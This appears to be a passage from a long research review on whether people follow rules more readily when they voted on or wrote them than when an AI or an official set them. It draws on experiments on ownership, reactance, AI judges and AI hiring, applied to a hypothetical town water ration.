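Evidence from outside the laboratory is closer to the town's situation but harder to interpret. Benjamin Olken's experiment in Indonesian villages compared development projects chosen by residents in a direct vote with projects chosen by local elites. According to Markussen and Tyran, users were more satisfied with the projects chosen by vote. But satisfaction is an opinion, and people don't have to give anything up to use a village well. A similar experiment in Afghanistan by Andrew Beath and colleagues is listed among the studies with mixed or insignificant results.

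In Uganda, Guy Grossman and Delia Baldassarri ran a cooperation game in which each group had a monitor who could punish members for contributing too little. Groups cooperated more when they had elected the monitor than when the researchers had picked one at random, even though the monitors had the same powers in both cases. This experiment is more about choosing who enforces a rule than choosing the rule itself. But an observational study of elections in Liberia found no such gain from democratic choice.

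The economist Pranab Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in southern India and found that farmers were less likely to break water rules when they had written the rules themselves. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, reached a similar conclusion in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the lasting institutions she described, most people subject to the rules can take part in changing them.

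But communities that manage to write their own water rules may already get along better than those that don't. Dal Bó and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this problem, which they raise about both Bardhan's study and Swiss research that found less tax evasion in cantons with more direct democracy. The farmers' rules may also be better because they draw on local knowledge, which Gallier reads as part of Ostrom's principle. If an AI already had this knowledge, the farmers' advantage would shrink to whatever they gain from having made the rule themselves.

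### When an AI writes the rule

In the Brown experiment the computer picked the rule at random, so nobody could think there was a reason for it. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested a rule that an AI had chosen. They showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins worth 10 cents each, which disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the coins that remained. The rule was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus, which took 12 seconds, so following it cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

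Among participants who learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of those who learned that another person on the same survey site had chosen it. The researchers had predicted more obedience to the human. The rates were similar even though participants felt closer to the other person than to ChatGPT, with average ratings of 5.7 and 3.9 on an 11-point scale.

So people seem no less likely to follow a rule merely because an AI chose it, at least when following it costs them about a dollar. The experiment doesn't show whether a vote would increase compliance, because both versions imposed the rule without one. Participants also had no stake in what the rule said, whereas farmers will have views about who should get the water.

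A trial in Wuhan comes nearer to combining the two questions. In *Endogenous AI-tocracy*, Bai, Wei and Xue (2023) planned to have some groups play a public goods game under an AI that scores each member's contributions, in one version with deductions for low scores. Other groups first vote on whether to have the AI, and a randomly chosen member's vote decides. The trial's public registration lists no results. The design would not fully isolate a premium in any case, because groups given the AI without a choice do not vote, so researchers cannot match people by how they voted.

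People can also choose a rule that they did not write. In *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2023), an AI learned to design a scheme for sharing the proceeds of a common fund among players who started with equal or unequal wealth, and a majority of players then voted for it. In the Brown, Hamburg and Mannheim experiments, the researchers wrote the rule, and participants could only approve or reject it or choose someone to do so for them. Any increase in compliance that these experiments found therefore came from approving a rule rather than drafting it.

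In the earlier illustration, the council could impose the AI's rule, worth 100 at full compliance but with only 60% complying, or let residents write their own, worth 85 at full compliance. It could also put the AI's rule to a vote. If approving a rule raised compliance by 14 points, as at Brown, the AI's rule would produce 100 × 0.74 = 74 and the residents' own rule 85 × 0.74 = 62.9, compared with 60 for the imposed rule. If approval didn't raise compliance, as Gallier's overall result allows, the AI's rule would produce 60 with or without a vote, and the residents' rule would produce 51. In both cases the AI's rule does better than the one residents would write, as long as they vote for it. But they might reject it. More than half the groups at Brown whose votes counted ended up without the rule that would have helped them.

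## Ownership, effort and resistance to being overruled

People sometimes follow a rule better when they chose it, but the voting experiments did not establish why. Psychologists have studied two possible reasons. People may cling to what they made or chose, and they may resist what somebody else chose for them. If both tendencies are strong, residents will defend a water ration they drafted and look for ways around one set by an AI.

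### Why people value what they made

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine" or "ours", whether or not it legally is. In a 2001 paper that proposed the theory but reported no experiment, Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks argued that people develop this feeling by controlling a thing, getting to know it closely and investing themselves in it. A farmer who spends ten evenings arguing over the ration does all three to some degree. The best-known evidence came later, from experiments in which people assembled cheap storage boxes.

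In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) gave 52 American students a plain IKEA box. Some assembled it, and the others got it ready-made. Each student then bid on the box. The researchers drew a price at random and sold the box at that price to anyone who had bid at least as much, so nobody could gain by bidding low. Students who had built the box bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48. In another experiment, people who folded origami frogs and cranes bid 23 cents for their own work. Other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for an expert's.

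The effect depended on finishing the job. People who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for a partner's set. People who built a set and then took it apart bid 43 cents for their own and 29 cents for a partner's, a difference that could be due to chance. Likewise, students who had to stop two steps before finishing a box bid 59 cents for it, while those who finished bid $1.46. A council that asks residents to draft a ration but then adopts the AI's version should therefore expect the drafting to create little attachment.

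The IKEA effect has held up fairly well. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, replicated it and concluded that psychological ownership produces it. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, pooled 45 studies and found that making something raised its value to the maker by 0.57 standard deviations on average. Several tests suggested that researchers had left weak results unpublished, and one correction for this reduced the figure to 0.38. The effect was larger in studies where making the product created a stronger feeling of ownership, though only 13 studies measured that feeling. Pelled suspects that effort matters mainly because it makes people feel that a thing is theirs. An experiment with children aged three to six suggested instead that the effect comes from the link between what they made and how they saw themselves.

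An older explanation is effort justification, the tendency to value something more because getting it was difficult or unpleasant. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested this in 1959 on 63 women who had signed up for a discussion group about sex. To join, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, some read only mild words, and some read nothing. All of them then heard the same dull discussion. Women who took the embarrassing test gave the discussion and its members an average total of 195 points, compared with 171 after the mild test. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson found a similar pattern in 1966 using electric shocks. By this explanation, long and tedious water meetings might help acceptance, because residents would want to believe that they had not wasted their evenings. But everyone in the 1959 experiment got into the group, and residents whose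 proposals fail may react more like the people who took their Lego apart.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Most residents would vote on a ration without drafting it, so it matters whether choosing alone has an effect. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts that it does. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their behaviour. Someone who has just turned down an attractive option can reduce this discomfort by deciding that the option was less attractive than it had seemed.

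In 1956 Jack Brehm asked 225 women to rate eight household products, such as a toaster, and let each woman take home one of two. When they rated the products again, they thought better of the one they had chosen and worse of the one they had rejected. Many later experiments used the same design. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that it could produce this result even if nobody's preferences had changed:

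1. A rating measures a preference imprecisely. A woman may give a toaster and a lamp 5 points each although she likes the toaster slightly more.
2. She therefore takes the toaster when she has to choose.
3. Her second ratings are imprecise too, but on average they reflect the preference she had all along, so the toaster now tends to score higher.
4. The gap between the two products has grown, and her tastes are the same as before.

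Chen and Risen checked this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. Their ratings still moved towards the item they later chose. The voting experiments had to solve the same selection problem.

Newer experiments avoid the flaw, for instance by having everyone rate the options twice and comparing people who choose between the two ratings with people who choose after both. A 2021 meta-analysis of 43 such studies still found that choosing changed preferences, by about 0.4 standard deviations. A different test, run by 39 laboratories in 2024, gave dissonance theory less support. Nearly 5,000 students wrote essays, some of them in favour of a policy they opposed. Arguing for the policy shifted their opinions towards it. According to the theory, this should happen mostly among students who felt free to refuse, but they shifted no more than the rest.

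Even a reliable effect of choosing would help mainly with the residents who voted for the ration, because those who voted against it have no uncomfortable choice to justify. This fits the experiment at Brown, where choosing the fine at first raised cooperation only among its supporters, but it fits Gallier's experiment poorly, because opponents there responded to the vote.

### The pyjama factory

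The first workplace test of whether participation reduces resistance to change took place in 1947 at the Harwood company's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Its workers, whose pay depended on how much they produced, resented having their jobs changed. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist, introduced job changes to several groups in different ways and published the results in 1948. French had studied under Kurt Lewin, who believed that democratic leadership was more efficient than autocracy.

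| Group | How the change came about | Who quit in 40 days | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | Managers announced the new job and pay rate and took questions | 17% | Stayed below its old level |
| 13 folders | Representatives helped design the job and set the rate | Nobody | Recovered in about two weeks |
| Two groups of 8 and 7 | Every member helped design the job and set the rate | Nobody | Recovered fastest, then rose about 14% above its old level |

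The pressers also filed grievances over the new rate, although it was slightly generous when checked. About two and a half months later, managers moved the 13 remaining pressers to another new job, this time with everyone taking part. Output recovered quickly and nobody quit. This second result is useful because the same people went through both procedures.

The management article *How to Deal With Resistance to Change* calls the study the most systematic of its kind in a factory. But the study has serious weaknesses, several of which are described in a history of the research, *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018). The 17% who quit were three people. The pressers already had a reputation for holding down their output, and Lewin had described them turning on a colleague who produced too much. The other groups received a much more vivid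 explanation, which included the fact that a finished garment sold for half the previous year's price. Some of their goodwill may have come from that explanation, since goals that a manager assigns with good reasons can work about as well as jointly set ones. They also helped set their own pay rates, so they may simply have got a better deal.

Desmond and Wilson mainly criticise the limits on what the workers could decide. The workers' union had won the right to negotiate pay rates at the end of 1946. William Gomberg, a union official, said that the union knew nothing of the experiment. The factory's owner thought this improbable, but confirmed that nobody had announced the research. A first draft of the 1948 paper mentioned that a strong union represented the workers, but the published version left this out. *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (Kristiansen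 and Bloch-Poulsen, 2017) also concludes that workers at Harwood had only a limited part in the decision. They could influence how to make the change but had no vote on whether to make it. Residents would have a similar role if a council let them design a ration but not decide whether to have one.

French and two colleagues repeated the test in a Norwegian shoe factory and reported in 1960 that participation made no difference to output. The workers had a say in smaller matters, such as who did which job, but not in how much to produce. Taking part improved attitudes mainly among workers who thought it proper to have such a say. Vollan's experiment in China suggested something similar about voting.

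### When an AI does the work

Recent experiments test how people's sense of ownership changes when an AI produces something for them. *Optimized but Unowned*, by Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), is the most relevant because it followed what people did afterwards. The researchers asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals. For the other half, a language model wrote three goals based on what the person had written, and the person retyped them word for word. Two weeks later, 332 of the participants reported whether they had acted on their goals.

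| Average result | Person wrote the goals | AI wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals, from 1 to 5 | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling of ownership, from 1 to 7 | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Goals acted on in two weeks, out of 3 | 1.95 | 1.43 |

The quality scores measure whether a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. Human raters who checked a sample agreed that the AI's goals were better. Yet 73% of people who wrote their own goals acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those who got their goals from the AI. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who may be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

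This is Tocqueville's trade-off between a law's wisdom and its power, measured in individuals. Multiplying quality by the share of goals acted on, as in the earlier model, gives 3.70 × 0.65 = 2.41 for people's own goals and 4.69 × 0.48 = 2.25 for the AI's. The comparison is rough, because a score for how well someone phrases a goal does not measure what achieving it is worth, but it suggests that a large gain in quality can disappear when people follow through less.

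The people in the AI group had voice, because the AI worked from their own account of their year. But they had no control over what it wrote, and voice alone did not make the goals feel like theirs. The researchers estimate that ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on action. However, they randomly assigned only who wrote the goals, so people who felt little ownership may have differed in other ways, as with perceived fairness in the Swedish experiments. The study also relied on people's own reports of what they did, and a personal goal depends on motivation much more than a ration does, because nobody else enforces it.

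*Vibe Interventions* (2026) describes earlier work in which people felt more ownership of AI-written text when they had more influence over it, but not just because the AI had personalised it. If rules work the same way, farmers might feel little ownership of a ration even if an AI tailored it perfectly to each farm.

Making users do a little more work can increase their sense of ownership. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, had 29 people ask an AI for short stories. In one version of the task, anyone who wrote a short request had to hold down a button before sending it. In another, they had to move a slider up and down many times. People wrote longer requests and felt more ownership of the stories, but found the work more frustrating. In a follow-up, AI suggestions lengthened the requests further but did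 not increase ownership. Everyone did the ordinary version first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Respondents did not feel that work was theirs when they had merely approved it. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They did feel ownership when they had led the work, revised it or rejected the AI's bad attempts, even if they could not have done it alone. Some who could not draw were proud of children's books that the AI had illustrated to their instructions. Respondents rarely felt ownership of something they did not understand. Only 52 people completed the survey, and most were heavy users of AI from the researchers' own networks.

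These answers suggest that residents could feel a ration was theirs if they set its aims and sent drafts back for revision, while the AI did the calculations. In the experiment at Brown, students only approved or rejected a fine. If approving something creates little ownership, the students' extra cooperation probably came from something else.

### One vote among thousands

The strongest evidence on ownership and effort comes from people who made something alone or in a small group. Norton and colleagues warn that joint work may spread ownership across many people and weaken each one's attachment to the result. People can still feel attached to shared work, however. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) notes that people who write Wikipedia articles together negotiate who may change what, and that this affects their pride and sense of responsibility. But these people write and edit the text themselves,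 whereas voting in a referendum takes each resident a few minutes and involves hardly any of the control, knowledge or effort that produce ownership.

Thirty residents who draft a ration for a town of 10,000 might become strongly attached to it, but the other 9,970 people would not have that reason to like it. Luxembourg's climate assembly faced the same difficulty with the wider public. The ownership argument for participation therefore supports small meetings where people do real work, but only weakly supports national votes.

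Attachment to a rule helps while the rule is good, but it also makes a bad rule harder to replace. The origami folders valued their work at nearly five times what anybody else would pay, and Norton and colleagues suggest that homeowners may overprice a house because they value a badly laid path they built themselves. In groups that write together, losing a sense of ownership can make people territorial, according to Joshi and Vogel. Suppose the residents' ration, worth 85 if everyone follows it, gets 80% compliance because people are proud of it. Suppose new measurements then show that the aquifer refills more slowly than expected, which cuts the rule's worth to 70. If pride keeps the residents from changing it, the rule now yields 70 × 0.8 = 56, less than the 60 from an imposed AI rule that adjusts to the new data.

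### The value of deciding for oneself

People may also want to make decisions for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured this preference. In each pair, one player had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. That player could keep the right or give it to the other player, and had to state the minimum effort they would require from the other player to give it up. At that minimum, the player considered keeping the right and giving it up to be equally good gambles.

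Later the researchers asked how much guaranteed money each player would accept in place of each gamble, with no decision attached. If players had valued control only for the money it could bring, the two amounts should have been equal. On average, the gamble that involved giving up control was worth 16.7% more, so players had demanded that much more in expected benefit before they would let someone else decide. A large majority placed some value on control for its own sake.

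Applied to the town, this figure means that someone with the average player's taste for control would find a rule of their own worth 85 as good as another person's rule worth about 99. That nearly cancels the AI's advantage, even if nobody cheats. But each player controlled the decision alone, whereas voters share control. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three motives for wanting control in France and Japan: independence from others, power and self-reliance. People in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. A vote that makes each household depend on its neighbours' choices seems unlikely to satisfy a wish for self-reliance. In one experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly valued the right to decide much less than individuals did, often hardly at all, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly.

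### Resisting a restriction

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that a person feels is being taken away. Brehm, who ran the household products experiment, proposed the theory in 1966. In an early test, he and three colleagues let people choose a record as a gift, then told some of them that one record was no longer available. Those people rated that record as much more desirable once they could not have it. The theory applies only when people believe they had the freedom to begin with, so a farmer who has always pumped at will should resent a ration more than a newcomer who has always had one.

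Most of the evidence since then comes from studies of persuasion. In 2013 Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants and found that messages people see as a threat to their freedom provoke a mix of anger and counterarguments, which makes the messages less persuasive. Employers may face a related problem, because some workers do less for a boss who restricts them. But most of the messages in Rains's studies gave advice, such as to drink less alcohol, which is easier to ignore than a legal limit on water.

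Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, asked why other research had found the opposite, that people talk themselves into liking what they cannot change. They proposed that people's response depends on how absolute a restriction is, meaning how complete, certain and permanent. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and would definitely do so. Others read that the change would happen if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

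Students who thought the change was certain liked lower limits more than students who read only the experts' view. Those who thought it was only likely liked them less than that comparison group, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. Both differences were clear among students who drove often (standardised effects of 0.41 and −0.40), but students who seldom drove showed no reliable change.

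The researchers then told 258 Americans about a ban on using mobile phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. Those told that the ban would definitely happen in their own country said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those told that officials might reject it said that phone use mattered more, to about the same degree whether the chance of rejection was small or reasonable. News of a ban in India had no effect on these answers. In *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science that there is no point in fighting a restriction one can do nothing about, but that wanting the forbidden thing more can motivate people to fight a restriction they might defeat.

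Each group in these experiments had only about 25 to 35 people, and they gave opinions on laws they had just read about. Laurin later found the same tendency around real events. In 2018, for example, she reported that people in San Francisco viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property more favourably after it took effect than shortly before.

### What this predicts for an AI decision nobody can undo

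If Laurin and colleagues are right, residents might resist an AI water ration less if they cannot reverse it. They would tell themselves that lawns waste water and that the farms had always used too much, and they would accept the ration without having had any say. If the council instead announced the ration as a proposal, with a month for objections and a vote at the end, the outcome would be open, which would encourage opponents to want their water more. On this theory, participation provokes reactance because it offers a chance of influence.

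The prediction has limits. A vote also settles the matter, so residents can start to rationalise a ration they voted on as soon as it is final, though perhaps less fully if they could repeal it next year. Laurin and colleagues count a rule as less than absolute if it is hard to enforce, so a ration that farmers can evade by pumping at night might provoke reactance even if no council could repeal it. People also have to believe that the rule is permanent. Laurin and colleagues suggest that citizens rationalise a regime while it seems immovable and turn against it when they learn that similar regimes have fallen, as in the Arab uprisings of 2011. If one town managed to switch off its AI, people in many other towns who had seemed content could therefore turn against theirs.

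Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise something sudden or abhorrent, such as a government taking over the arranging of all marriages. Cutting an orchard's water by a third is far less extreme, but an AI that irreversibly took control of a town's water overnight might be closer to their example.

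## Do people resist decisions made by AI?

Residents may dislike the AI's water ration because a machine set it, because they had no say in it, because it takes too much of their water, or because nobody will listen if the AI has made a mistake about their farm. Only the complaint about having no say directly supports the argument from acceptance. The council could address the others by putting a person in charge, changing the ration or hearing appeals.

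Many studies don't separate objections to a machine making the decision from objections to having no say in it. They compare an AI that decides alone with a human official, or with an official who approves what the AI suggests. But if an AI sets a ration for farmers, an official's approval gives the farmers no say in it, and they could have a say without any official by voting on it.

| Who draws up the ration | Residents cannot change it | Residents can change it |
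|---|---|---|
| An official | The water commissioner sets it | The commissioner proposes it and residents vote |
| An AI | The AI sets it | The AI proposes it and residents vote |

Most experiments on AI compare an official's decisions with an AI's when nobody else can change them. They therefore don't test the argument from acceptance, which is about the difference residents' influence makes, whoever draws up the ration.

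Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, tested the effect of keeping control separately from the effect of who decides. In the first of their three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their income in shares and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each option promised a profit of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the investor or went ahead without asking. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, too close to the midpoint of 4 to show a real preference. The three experiments had 841 participants in total and also covered dating. Across them, the researchers found little sign that people reject an algorithm just because it is an algorithm. People cared about how much control they kept and how much they stood to gain, and the relative importance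 of the two depended on the topic.

So people do seem to mind losing control, whether to a person or a machine, but they may need only a little of it. Dietvorst and two colleagues found in 2018 that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustment was too small to improve them much. The evidence on investors may not apply to voters, though, because investors decide alone.

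### AI in government

Political decisions are closer to the town's case. In April 2019, German researchers gave 572 people a text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. Everyone saw the same budget, but some read that EU politicians had decided on it, some that an AI had done so alone, and some that politicians had passed it after an AI suggested it. The table shows how much lower people rated each AI version than the politicians' version on a five-point scale.

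| Rating | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| People could take part and have influence | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| The process was fair and appropriate | No reliable difference | 0.35 lower |
| The budget would meet its goals | No reliable difference | 0.22 lower |
| Acceptance of the decision | No reliable difference | 0.35 lower |

People thought less of the AI's budget even though it was identical to the politicians' budget, so in this case a good result was not enough to win equal approval. Acceptance recovered when politicians made the final decision, but people's sense of having a say did not fully recover. Even the politicians' version scored only 1.90 out of 5 for participation. The politicians' approval may have mattered partly because voters can remove some of them. The participants were unpaid volunteers with more education than most Germans,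 and they were judging an arrangement that the researchers thought unlikely to come about soon.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, built on this work with an experiment that compared an AI with citizen participation. In the summer of 2022 they asked 1,205 Germans about a plan for siting wind turbines. Some read that an AI had proposed the sites, using data that included local acceptance of turbines. The rest read that a citizens' council had chosen them. In both versions the regional authority gave the final approval.

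People saw more opportunity to take part when there was a council, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, but they did not think its process fairer or its plan more likely to succeed. Their willingness to accept the decision differed by only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. Acceptance depended far more on enthusiasm for wind power, with each extra point of enthusiasm going with 0.88 more points of acceptance.

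This is evidence against the argument from acceptance, since visible participation by citizens raised only people's sense of having a say. The evidence is limited, though, because respondents read about a council rather than sitting on one, and few are likely to have expected a turbine near their home. Lünich and colleagues cite earlier research in which half of Germans accepted wind farms in general but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their home. They also warn that the two versions differed in more than the presence of AI, so the experiment compares the two arrangements as a whole.

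Half the participants in each version also read a statement by Germany's economics minister that described energy as a weapon, to test whether a threat to national security would make people more willing to let an AI make decisions. The statement made no reliable difference, perhaps because Russia had invaded Ukraine a few months earlier and everybody was already thinking about energy. Declaring a drought emergency may likewise do little to make a council's residents accept decisions made by an AI.

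Polls about AI in politics generally show less support, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Lünich and colleagues cite a 2023 German survey in which only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. In a 2019 survey for the Center for the Governance of Change in Spain, 25% of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, ranging from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. When the same centre asked in 2021 about replacing some members of parliament with an AI, 51% of Europeans liked the idea. That question let people express disapproval of politicians, much as the 1998 American question about experts did.

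Lünich and colleagues suggest that people who are sceptical of AI in politics in the abstract judge it more pragmatically when it has a specific task. General attitudes also predict specific judgments poorly. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) reports a survey of 610 mostly young Italians in which trust in automation correlated at only 0.15 to 0.26 with most measures of willingness to defer to an AI, for example over criminal cases or credit.

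### A hearing before a machine

AI is harder to accept as a judge than as a planner, because people go to court to be heard. The Nation (2026) argued that robot judges "are not deliberating; they're just computing", and so cannot reproduce the feeling of being listened to. If that is correct, a polite AI that invites every farmer to describe his needs would win little extra acceptance by asking.

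In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked a large sample of Americans to read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentence and rate how fair the procedure was. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the reasons for the decision. Participants rated the human judges as fairer. According to Innovation Origins, the human judges averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale of procedural fairness and the AI judges slightly less.

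A hearing made the process seem fairer whether the judge was a human or an AI, so much of the gap in perceived fairness between them remains when both hold hearings. The gap can close when the AI offers something the human court does not, such as a hearing in a type of case that human judges decide on paper. This comparison is realistic because human courts have too little time to hear everyone, a limit an AI does not have.

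The researchers also looked at why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about the judge's accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more of the gap than beliefs about whether litigants had a voice or whether the judge understood their position. This counts against The Nation's argument and implies that the gap should shrink as people learn how accurate AI is. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the participants were reading about somebody else's case. A person who has just lost custody of a child may care much more about who heard the case.

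The fairness gap closes more easily when a human makes the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two further experiments with 7,651 participants, adding a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation before deciding. The gap disappeared, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In another experiment, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated decisions by AI judges as less fair but saw little difference between human judges and judges working with an AI.

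The larger study warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The result is also awkward for the argument from acceptance, because the people affected have no influence when an official only glances at the file. If a signature is enough to make an AI's decision seem as fair as a human's, the town could have an official sign the ration instead of holding meetings.

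The official might make the ration a little worse. Sele and Chugunova found in 2024 that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. Suppose the official's changes cut the value of the AI's rule from 100 to 95. Compliance would then have to rise only from 60% to just over 63% for the town to be better off. Nobody has shown that a signature would raise compliance at all, because these experiments measured how fair a process seemed. The Swedish experiments found that perceived fairness is a poor guide to what a procedure can do.

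### Getting what one asked for

Outcomes matter as much with AI as with human authorities, judging by an experiment with 929 people in Germany (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025, *AI Resource Allocation*). Participants believed that they and 40 other people were testing an AI that would allocate work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. For each of these, they entered their preferences and then learned whether they had got what they wanted. In fact, the researchers had randomly chosen which two each participant would get and which two they would not.

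Whether people got their preferred option was the strongest predictor of whether they accepted the decision. It also had the largest effect on how fair they thought the process was, how much they trusted the AI, and whether they would use it again. Participants received either no explanation, a short summary of what the AI had considered, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network, and the explanations made no difference overall. In the DeepMind experiment, players had preferred a rule that the researchers could explain, but that rule also divided the pool differently, which may have mattered more than the explanation.

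People accepted the AI's decisions more readily when they saw the task as mechanical and less readily when they thought it needed a human touch. On a scale from 0 (entirely human) to 100 (entirely mechanical), the average ratings of the four tasks were between 44 and 50, but individual ratings varied widely. For example, a farmer who sees rationing as arithmetic may accept an AI making the decisions, while a neighbour who sees it as a question of who deserves to survive the drought may find that intolerable.

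The AI made every decision in this experiment, so the results cannot show whether people would have reacted better to the same decisions from a person. All the participants had voice, since they were asked for their preferences, but the losers still resented the result.

### Job seekers who chose between hiring systems

Employers already use AI to reject people at scale, so job applicants have more reason than most to think about what they want from it. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and had them choose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The researchers varied six features of every system independently and at random, including who decided and how many qualified applicants it wrongly rejected, so they could estimate how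 much each feature mattered on its own.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions, instead of the AI deciding alone | 0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human decides among the applicants the AI lets through, instead of the AI deciding alone | 0.257 |
| A rejected applicant can have a human look again (appeal) | 0.156 |
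| Applicants can ask for a human from the start (opt-out) | 0.129 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 0.068 |

Across the two kinds of human involvement, having a human decision-maker raised a system's chance of winning a comparison by about 27 percentage points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. An employer that made its AI much more accurate but also removed the human could therefore end up with a system that applicants like no better than the old one.

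Wang and colleagues wanted to know why people value such safeguards. Thibaut and Walker's theory of self-protection and Lind and Tyler's theory of standing differ on how much people's support for them should depend on a system's error rate. Suppose appeals correct half of all wrongful rejections. If a system wrongly rejects 30 of every 100 qualified applicants, appeals help 15 of them, but if it wrongly rejects 10, appeals help only 5. People who want an appeal only as protection should value it much more in the system that makes more errors.

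The value of an appeal hardly changed as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The researchers had said in advance they would treat a change of less than 0.05 as negligible, and the change for appeals also passed a stricter test with a threshold of 0.03. The values of the opt-out and the audit held steady too. The value of human involvement fell from 0.285 at the lowest error rate to 0.239 at the highest, so if anything people wanted a human slightly less when the system made more mistakes, though that drop depends on the statistical method.

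This is good evidence that people value appeals for more than correcting errors. If they value them partly as a sign that their objections count, they will still want to be able to appeal the decisions of an AI that seldom errs, and better performance won't make up for the lack of an appeal. That would count against the view that good results are enough for people to accept a decision.

But other explanations fit the data. Wang and colleagues note that applicants may doubt that appeals work at a firm that makes so many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the firm makes fewer mistakes than it admits. Either belief could hide a real wish for protection. The participants also never learned how often a human would make mistakes.

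The experiment also doesn't show that people would want the right to appeal decisions made by an almost perfect AI, because even the best system in it rejected one in ten qualified applicants, which is often enough to make an appeal useful. For highly capable AI, the most important question is whether people would give anything up for that right if the AI wrongly rejected only one applicant in a thousand, which the experiment didn't test.

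The choices were also hypothetical. Participants could not turn down both systems, and their appeals took no time or effort, unlike real ones. Other researchers have found weaker effects of human oversight. In a lending study by Yurrita and colleagues, for example, adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people thought the decision was. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because a supervisor does not clearly decide anything, whereas their own question specified who had the final say.

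The researchers asked the same people two further questions, which show the gap between opinion and conduct most directly. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% thought it illegitimate but intended to apply anyway. People who need a job will submit to a system they object to, as farmers who need water may have to.

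None of the features in the experiment lets applicants help write the hiring rules. An appeal lets them contest the result in their own case. This suggests a modest reform for the town, in which the AI sets the ration and a farmer who thinks it has misjudged his well can ask a person to review the decision.

### Do people obey AI?

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and another 12% on experiments within surveys, so there is much more evidence on what people think of AI than on how they act when it gives them an order. In the experiment with disappearing coins, people followed a costly rule equally often whether ChatGPT or another person had chosen it.

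Experiments with robots give mixed results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews several of them. People obeyed a robot security guard more often if they thought it more humanlike. They were less likely to go along with punishments that a robot administered, and they protested more when a robot rather than a person told them to continue a tedious computer task. But in one study, people followed whichever team member had authority, human or robot. A robot in a laboratory has only the authority that the experimenter gives it, so these results may reveal little about how people would respond to an AI that acts for an elected council.

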